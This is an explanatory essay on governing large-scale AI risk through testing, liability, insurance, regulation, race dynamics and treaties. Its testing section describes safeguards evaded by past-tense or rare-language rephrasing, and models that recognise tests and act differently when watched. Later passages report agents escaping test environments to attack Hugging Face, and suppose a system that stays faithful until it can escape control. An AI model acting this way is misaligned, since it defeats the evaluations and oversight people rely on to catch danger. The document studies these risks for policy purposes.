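Governments can manage the risks of AI systems that read X-rays by requiring tests before release, allowing lawsuits after an injury, and using insurance to pay for losses. These tools rely on six conditions that largely held for wrist fractures: a known use, many comparable cases, largely independent failures, identifiable victims and causes, someone able to pay, and time to correct mistakes. Large-scale AI risks can break all six, though different risks do so in different ways. For example, economists have plenty of data on unemployment but struggle to identify what caused it, while extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit.

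### What a passed test proves

The developer of a general-purpose model can test only a sample of its possible uses, and the model often behaves differently in the rest. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Safeguards have similar gaps. Some models that refuse a harmful request will answer it if it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into a language that was rare in their training data.

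The lack of past disasters also makes it hard to rule out rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent test runs, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would still pass all 1,000 about one time in 20 (0.997^1,000). At a million uses a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable when the model is recommending restaurants, but not when a failure means helping someone make a deadly virus. Ruling out a one-in-a-billion failure rate with the same confidence would take about three billion runs without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

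Tests can also be dangerous. OsteoDetect could be evaluated without causing any wrist fractures, but to find out whether a model can help build a weapon, evaluators may have to ask it to try. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing an AI model reveals less about how it behaves in real use if the model can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which were evaluations. On the measure from the OsteoDetect study, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

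A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one while working on a task. Li and colleagues therefore treat models' scores when asked as an upper limit on what they notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. But models sometimes mention unprompted that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator thought the results would be unreliable.

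It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 200 harmful requests to 35 models that anyone can download, and varied the description of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the response, which suggests that a test can make a model look safer than it is. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when they were told that the situation was real, which doesn't fit a simple explanation that models behave well only when they think they are being tested.

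Some models that seem good at spotting tests are mostly recognising the layout of test questions. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separated format from purpose, several such models fell to about chance. These models were smaller and weaker than those at the frontier, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

Even so, the calculation above would not hold for a model that behaves well only in tests, because even a million clean runs would give no information about its behaviour elsewhere. One remedy is to build tests from real conversations. In 2025 Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having a new model write a replacement. These tests look realistic because most of their content is real. However, they cover only situations that users have already created, which would not ordinarily include offering a model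 control of a power grid.

### Too early or too late

Governments therefore have to decide with poor evidence. Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the **evidence dilemma**. It is worse for AI because capabilities improve within months, while major laws take years. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during negotiations.

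David Collingridge described an older version of this problem, now called the **Collingridge dilemma**, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, for example, went on sale in 1923, and car makers and refineries came to rely on it. Scientists later established how badly lead harms children, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars didn't stop until 2021.

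The evidence dilemma is mainly about what could go wrong while a government waits, whereas Collingridge emphasised that changing course gets harder over time. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse. A tax authority could do this by trying an AI system in one region before dismissing staff in the others.

Waiting is a much better option for some risks than for others. A government that is two years late in helping unemployed people does them real harm, but it can still help. Engineers could learn from the Comet crashes, but nobody would be left to investigate an extinction, so we would have to learn from smaller failures beforehand.

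### A trillion-dollar claim

The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, as long as it could pay them. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million, or one cent for every dollar of expected harm.

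Suppose the firm's engineers propose a safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the risk. It would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion but the firm's own expected loss by only $50 million, so a firm that cared only about money would reject it. Raising the possible damage to $5 trillion wouldn't change the firm's calculation, because $1 trillion would already bankrupt it. The largest AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but much of that value depends on hopes of future profit, which a disaster on this scale could destroy.

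The type of liability also matters, according to Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the safeguard costs $80 million instead. Under strict liability, buying it still saves the firm only $50 million. Under negligence, buying it saves the full $100 million if a court would accept it as reasonable care, so the firm has a reason to buy it. Negligence loses this advantage once a safeguard costs more than $100 million, and Ramakrishnan accepts that no liability rule deals adequately with harms that would bankrupt a developer.

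Victims also have to show who caused the harm. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility may be divided among a model's developer, the company that built a product on it, the business that used the product, and the user. The developer's records of how it managed the risk are often secret.

Liability can give developers reasons to act less safely. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's servers, the logs may help victims prove it, but if he downloads the model and runs it himself, they may never find out which model he used. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer could therefore face fewer successful claims by releasing its model for download, which is riskier. A developer also has a reason to avoid studying its models' dangers too closely, since a worrying internal study could become evidence against it in court. This is especially harmful in AI because much of the expertise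 needed to study the most advanced models is inside the companies that make them.

Unemployment mostly falls outside this system. A bookkeeper who loses her job to accounting software normally can't sue its developer, because selling a better or cheaper product is not a legal wrong. She would have no claim even if the developer could afford to pay and admitted that its software had replaced her.

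### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss. If an AI system caused limited harm in a way that revealed a much larger danger, the developer would also pay for the risk it had imposed on everyone else.

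Suppose the same flaw also has a 50% chance of causing a small incident, such as an agent stealing money from a few customers before the firm stops it. Because that chance is only 50%, a court would have to award $20 billion after a small incident to make the firm bear the full $10 billion of expected harm. The firm has only $10 billion, so its expected payment would be about $5 billion, which is half the expected harm but 50 times the $100 million it faced before. If the $1 billion safeguard also halved the chance of a small incident, it would now save the firm about $2.5 billion and be worth buying.

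This works only if small incidents are fairly common. If the chance of one were 2%, the expected payment for near misses would be at most $200 million. Weil summarized the paper online in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and in the discussion of that summary he concedes that the proposal wouldn't work well if developers expected few warnings. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that there might be no warnings, because a system that understood its situation could serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape their control.

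A developer could also prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might block its agents from customers' bank accounts but leave the agents' goals unchanged. Weil recognises this danger and would base the damages partly on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. But a court would then have to estimate both that link and the probability of a catastrophe, which informed people put anywhere from well below 1% to more than 10%.

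American law would probably have to change too. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. He thinks the change is more likely to come through legislation.

Weil argues that negligence can't cover the decision to build a dangerous model, because a court has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may have been none. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent, just as it can be negligent to sell a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take.

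They also differ on how much to expect from the courts. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, says liability addresses the main problem directly, because developers would pay for risks they now impose on others. Liability also doesn't require officials to know which safeguard is best. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt. The numerical example supports his approach for the largest risks, because liability's incentive weakens as soon as the damage exceeds what the firm owns, and for extinction, firms could only be made to pay for near misses.

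### Why insurers are withdrawing

An insurer could add its own money to the firm's, but shared AI models make failures less independent, which makes insurance more expensive. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so a $50 million reserve is ample. If raising that money costs 8% a year, the insurer has to charge each business about $10,400 a year.

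If all 10,000 businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the total expected loss is still $100 million. But the insurer now faces a 1% chance of a $10 billion bill, and needs another $9.9 billion in reserve to be sure it can pay. Each business's premium rises to about $89,000, nearly nine times its expected loss of $10,000. Many businesses would go without cover at that price.

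In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

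By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. The article argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively forbidden. However, approval only allows an insurer to exclude AI, and the percentage doesn't show how many policies do. Some businesses may also carry on without cover, leaving their victims to bear losses the businesses can't pay.

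Insurers might still make AI safer by refusing to cover careless customers, but people disagree about whether this improved cybersecurity. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, in Tech Policy Press, credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with making measures such as multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, also draw on the history of cyber insurance but doubt that liability and insurance will do much for AI safety. Multi-factor authentication is simple and insurers can check for it, but nobody has an equally simple measure that keeps an advanced AI system under control.

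Several start-ups now sell AI insurance or help insurers to price it. An employee of one such company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, hopes that insurers will identify and spread good safety practices, but also considers the possibility that outside checks will become a box-ticking exercise.

### Compulsory cover and public money

A government could require developers to buy insurance. In a talk at the Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposed that the required amount grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to convince an insurer to cover it, and the insurer would lose money if it misjudged the risk. In the running example, a $10 billion policy would double the money available to victims, but they could still recover only two cents for each dollar of damage.

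Compulsory insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on proposals for California, argues that a company has little to insure if victims can't sue it. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

Another source of money is the catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which investors deposit money with a separate company and the AI developer pays them regular interest. If a specified AI catastrophe happens, the investors lose their deposit, which goes towards the losses. Governments could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence. But all the world's catastrophe bonds were worth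 only about $60 billion at the end of 2025, or 6% of a trillion-dollar loss.

Only governments could cover much more than that. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers excluded terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses so that they would cover it again. The programme now has a limit of $100 billion a year. A similar programme for AI could keep hospitals and small firms insured against a widespread failure, but it could also make developers less careful unless the government charged them for the risk or inspected their work. Money also can't replace doctors who no longer know how to work without AI, and it would be of no use after extinction.

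### Duties before and after release

The EU's AI Act requires companies to act before anyone has been harmed. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Unlike a court that has to wait for a catastrophe, the Commission can fine a company while it is still able to pay. It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these powers, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

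Under the Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must finish its risk assessment before releasing a model, and if the risks are unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company must also set levels of risk in advance, describe the safeguards each level requires, and estimate when its models will reach the next level. This makes it harder to relax the rules just before a profitable release. But the company sets the levels itself, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone else to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

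American states have started by requiring disclosure. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report their models' risks and the safeguards against them. The law caps financial penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). That is a hundredth of the expected payment in the example above, which was already far too small.

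Illinois has gone further with a law on audits. An audit can reveal that a company has skipped its own tests or left out an embarrassing result, but its value depends on the auditor's independence. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations that now test their models. Some of these founders may still own shares in the companies, and their organisations rely on the companies' goodwill for access. A legal right to inspect models would remove that reliance but not the financial conflict of interest, and auditors would still have to use tests that models may recognise as tests.

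Incident reporting helps with the shortage of past cases. The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It also requires them to keep records beforehand, because evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time anyone notices the damage. To encourage honesty, it specifies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Regulators could use these reports to notice when the same flaw appears at several companies, or when agents escape from tests more often.

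Job losses are much harder to report as incidents, because a firm that hires two fewer graduates has no single event to report. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers announcing mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and hardly any said yes in the first year.

### Stress tests

Regulators can also examine how well a system would cope with a failure. In 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators asked 19 large banks how much they would lose if house prices kept falling and unemployment passed 10%. Ten of the banks needed about $75 billion more capital in total. Regulators could similarly ask every bank and hospital how it would cope if an AI model that many of them use stopped working for a week. This kind of stress test is useful when there are few past cases, because it doesn't require knowing how likely the failure is. But its designers have to think of the right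 scenario, and regulators don't know which models many organisations use.

The tools reach very different parts of the problem:

| Tool | Shared failures | Unemployment | Loss of human influence | Loss of control and extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests before release | Flaws in one model, but rarely interactions between many | No | Hardly | Only if the model behaves normally in tests |
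| Liability | If victims can prove the cause and the firm can pay | No | No | Near misses only |
| Private insurance | Small failures | No | No | No |
| Article 55 duties | Flaws in the most capable models | Hardly | Hardly | Loss of control is a main target |
| Audits | Poor safety practices at developers | No | Hardly | Poor safety practices at developers |
| Incident reports | Yes | No | Hardly | Early warnings |
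| Stress tests | Yes | Public finances and benefits | Dependence on AI in government | Little |

Most of these tools are aimed at a model or its developer. This makes sense for loss of control, because a developer can change or withhold a dangerous model. But a developer has little control over unemployment. It could estimate how many jobs its model might replace, but it doesn't decide whether a bank hires trainees. Hacker and colleagues cite researchers who make a similar criticism of the AI Act as a whole. Financial regulators learned to monitor the financial system as well as individual banks, while the Act still assesses risk mainly by individual model and use.

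For unemployment, it is better to stress-test the public budget. American states pay unemployment benefits from their own funds, and the federal government recommends that each fund hold enough to pay about a year of benefits at the level of earlier bad years. More than 20 states had to borrow after the pandemic began, even though the surge in unemployment was brief. A finance ministry could test a harsher scenario, such as five years of 12% unemployment and falling wage-tax revenue, without first settling whether AI will cause it.

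## Competition between developers and between states

If a developer withholds a dangerous model, a competitor may release a similar one a month later, leaving the careful developer with fewer customers and the public no safer. Companies can therefore end up taking a risk that all of them recognise. They keep the gains from moving quickly, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

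### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B share a market worth $10 billion in profit. Each can spend six more months on safety or rush its model out. If both make the same choice, each gets $5 billion. If only one rushes, it gets $8 billion and leaves $2 billion for the other. Each rushed model also adds a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. Each developer would bear $1 billion of that and everyone else $8 billion. The table gives the payoffs in billions of dollars, with A's first:

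| | B is careful | B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **A rushes** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

This is a **prisoner's dilemma**. A and B each earn $2 billion more by rushing, whatever the other does. So they both rush and earn $3 billion each, instead of the $5 billion each would earn if both were careful, and other people bear $16 billion of expected harm. Trust doesn't help, because A would rush even if it were certain that B would be careful. A penalty of more than $2 billion for rushing would solve the problem.

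Now suppose a developer that rushed alone would face another $3 billion in expected damages, because a court could compare it with its more careful rival. If both rushed, the court might accept that as normal practice. Rushing alone now pays $4 billion instead of $7 billion, so A does best by copying B. This coordination problem is often called an **assurance game**. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A expects 1 + 4p billion dollars from being careful and 3 + p billion from rushing. A will be careful if p is above two-thirds, so inspectors who could vouch for B might be enough to keep A from rushing.

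OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, describes the company making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Better information would solve that problem if each developer prefers to be careful when the others are (an assurance game), but not if each gains by cutting safety whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma), and nobody knows the developers' real payoffs.

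Developers can also have reason to be careful if they compete repeatedly. If B would respond to one rush by rushing in every later round, A gains $2 billion by rushing now but loses $2 billion in each later round. Being careful is then at least as profitable for A if every round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. But the threat of retaliation doesn't deter developers who expect a single model to decide the race.

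### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

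The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capabilities, even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own safety, the two effects balance:

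se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, so that dropping all precautions can just make up for the largest possible gap in capability, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

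| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostile teams take more risks because losing hurts them more. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. But more teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ, the relative importance of capability, at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that neglected safety.

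Surprisingly, teams can take more risks when they know their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know neither. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close will cut safety to stay ahead.

These percentages depend on the assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that safety always slows teams down, and that teams cannot make binding agreements, so they should not be read as forecasts. The model also leaves out harm to everyone outside the race. In an online discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, a reader objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The objection is a good one for everyday reliability, since few customers would keep an agent that deleted their files, but it is weaker for rare disasters, which customers may not foresee.

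### What companies and governments did in 2026

None of the main steps towards restraint in 2026 created a legal limit on how fast companies could develop AI. The binding rules came from laws such as the EU's AI Act.

| Step | Kind of commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's revised scaling policy, February | Conditional on its lead over competitors |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | Request to the US government |
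| OpenAI's pause, September | Unilateral and temporary |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Unilateral by Anthropic, then matched by OpenAI |
| White House accord, September | Joint but voluntary |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Agreement to communicate |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | Unilateral and temporary |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Binding if passed |
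| UK's proposed G20 compact, for 2027 | Not yet agreed |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the February revision, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the payoff table's terms, Anthropic no longer promised to accept $1 billion while its rival took $7 billion.

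Yet by August, the leading developers seemed to be slowing down together without any formal agreement, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). In September, after its agents had escaped their test environments, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost". The race model doesn't explain this well. The incidents may have convinced developers that they would bear more of the harm themselves. Developers may also have been willing to pause because a few weeks' delay wouldn't lose them the race.

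The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In the first, each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In the second, companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this coordination difficult. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first.

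Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Endorsing it was easy, but even giving evaluators access has proved difficult. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have let evaluators in but not given them the full access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property. That is a serious weakness in a plan that relies on evaluators to verify everything else.

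The White House accord of 29 September calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method, so results may not be comparable between companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

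In November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on its successor's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic could extend the delay, and Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

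Amodei wants a law to go further, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one, except for safety work. It would also let regulators block training above certain capability thresholds if safety had not kept up, though he gave no values for them. He wants the rules to be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

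OpenAI's statement, released within hours, proposes limits on how much smarter than people an AI may become. Developers could pass each threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, but the statement doesn't name anyone to enforce this. To help create a shared measure, OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The race model suggests this is dangerous because a company that can see a rival catching up may neglect safety. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. In an assurance game, developers need information about their rivals' safety, which a perplexity score doesn't provide.

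### Between states

Governments face a similar problem, but no court or regulator has authority over them. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

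Its usefulness depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call, according to investor Stephen Wu in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed keeping AI "under human control", according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), which drew on the Chinese government's account.

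British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a wider agreement, a "Manchester Compact" that the G20 group of major economies would adopt in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims as human control, transparency from developers, independent assessment and public benefit. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. That will be hard because the American government is resisting international regulation, according to a Politico analysis that enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* summarised in December.

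### Can competition make AI safer?

Competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks people who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that applicants can see, such as publishing safety research, but it is less likely to work for precautions hidden inside a training process.

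Amodei also admits that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards inadequate.

A slowdown by the most careful developer can make everyone less safe. Suppose this developer has a 60% chance of finishing first, and its AI would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, while its careless rival's AI would have a 30% chance. The overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. If the careful developer slows down, it cuts its own risk to 2%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 30%, so the overall risk rises to about 22%. If its lead were large enough to keep its chance of finishing first at 60%, slowing down would reduce the overall risk to about 13%. If the rival also slowed down and halved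 its own risk, the overall risk would be about 7%.

This supports Anthropic's decision to make any pause depend on the size of its lead, but a company that judges its own lead has an incentive to conclude that it is too small for a pause. Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep American limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make the risk of losing it during a pause manageable.

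Talk of a race can also help create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race could encourage governments and companies to cut corners on safety. In the assurance game, A will rush if it merely believes that B is likely to rush, and B may then rush too. During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviets had at most about 25 launchers for long-range missiles, but Kennedy had already asked Congress for more American missiles. But avoiding the word "race" would not remove real competition, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would make no difference.

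### How countries verified the ban on CFCs

The Montreal Protocol shows that rivals can agree to limit a shared hazard. CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production and consumption of CFCs, and they later agreed to ban them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

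Compliance was fairly easy to check. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Each country reports its production, imports and exports, so officials can compare one country's exports with another's imports. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using measurements from South Korea and Japan. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

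The Montreal Protocol gave countries incentives to join its phase-out of CFCs. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for alternatives. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions made it worthwhile for each country to join once enough others had. Companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, but AI developers have no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

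Parts of the AI industry would be just as easy to count, because few companies make advanced chips and the largest data centres are visible from space. A treaty that limited computing power could use chip sales and electricity records much as the Montreal Protocol uses trade figures. But Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do, which nobody can measure without testing it. The United States and China would have to let inspectors in to run those tests.

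## The case that AI is a normal technology

A treaty that limits computing power makes sense if the main danger comes from building more capable models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it comes mostly from how people and organisations use them. In April 2025 they set out this position in an essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They argue that:

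1. Capability differs from adoption. A better model changes the economy only after firms have built products with it and people have changed how they work.
2. Adoption takes decades in consequential settings such as medicine, because mistakes there are costly.
3. People can keep control of AI through the organisations and infrastructure around it, even if the model itself is unreliable.
4. Governments should make society better at withstanding harm (resilience) instead of restricting who can have powerful AI (nonproliferation).

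A normal technology can still do harm. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that calling AI normal doesn't put it on a level with a hammer or a toothbrush. He and Kapoor think AI may cause massive job losses in some occupations, greater inequality, mass surveillance and a decline of democracy, much as the Industrial Revolution brought overcrowded cities and harsh working conditions. They call these risks systemic and consider them far more important than extinction if AI is normal. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, their case isn't an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

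### Capability and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. For example, if 40% of workers each used a chatbot for one hour of a 40-hour week, it would play a part in 1% of all work.

Both figures have since grown. The economists who ran the survey, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that 55% of adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025. By their later measure, the share of work hours spent using it rose from 4.1% to 5.7% in nine months. If the share kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach half of all work hours by about 2030, though growth usually slows as a technology spreads. Using AI for a task is also a much smaller change than reorganising a company around it.

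AI capabilities can improve quickly without much change in unemployment. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI scored less than 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. American unemployment hardly moved in the same period. Good test results also don't guarantee useful work. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their research, includes two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering needed to investigate unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

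The first premise has therefore held up well. But this does little to settle the larger dispute, because people who expect an abrupt change later also expect a gap between tests and jobs until AI can do nearly everything a person can.

### Decades or years?

Electric motors didn't clearly raise factory productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, since a car can't learn by crashing thousands of times.

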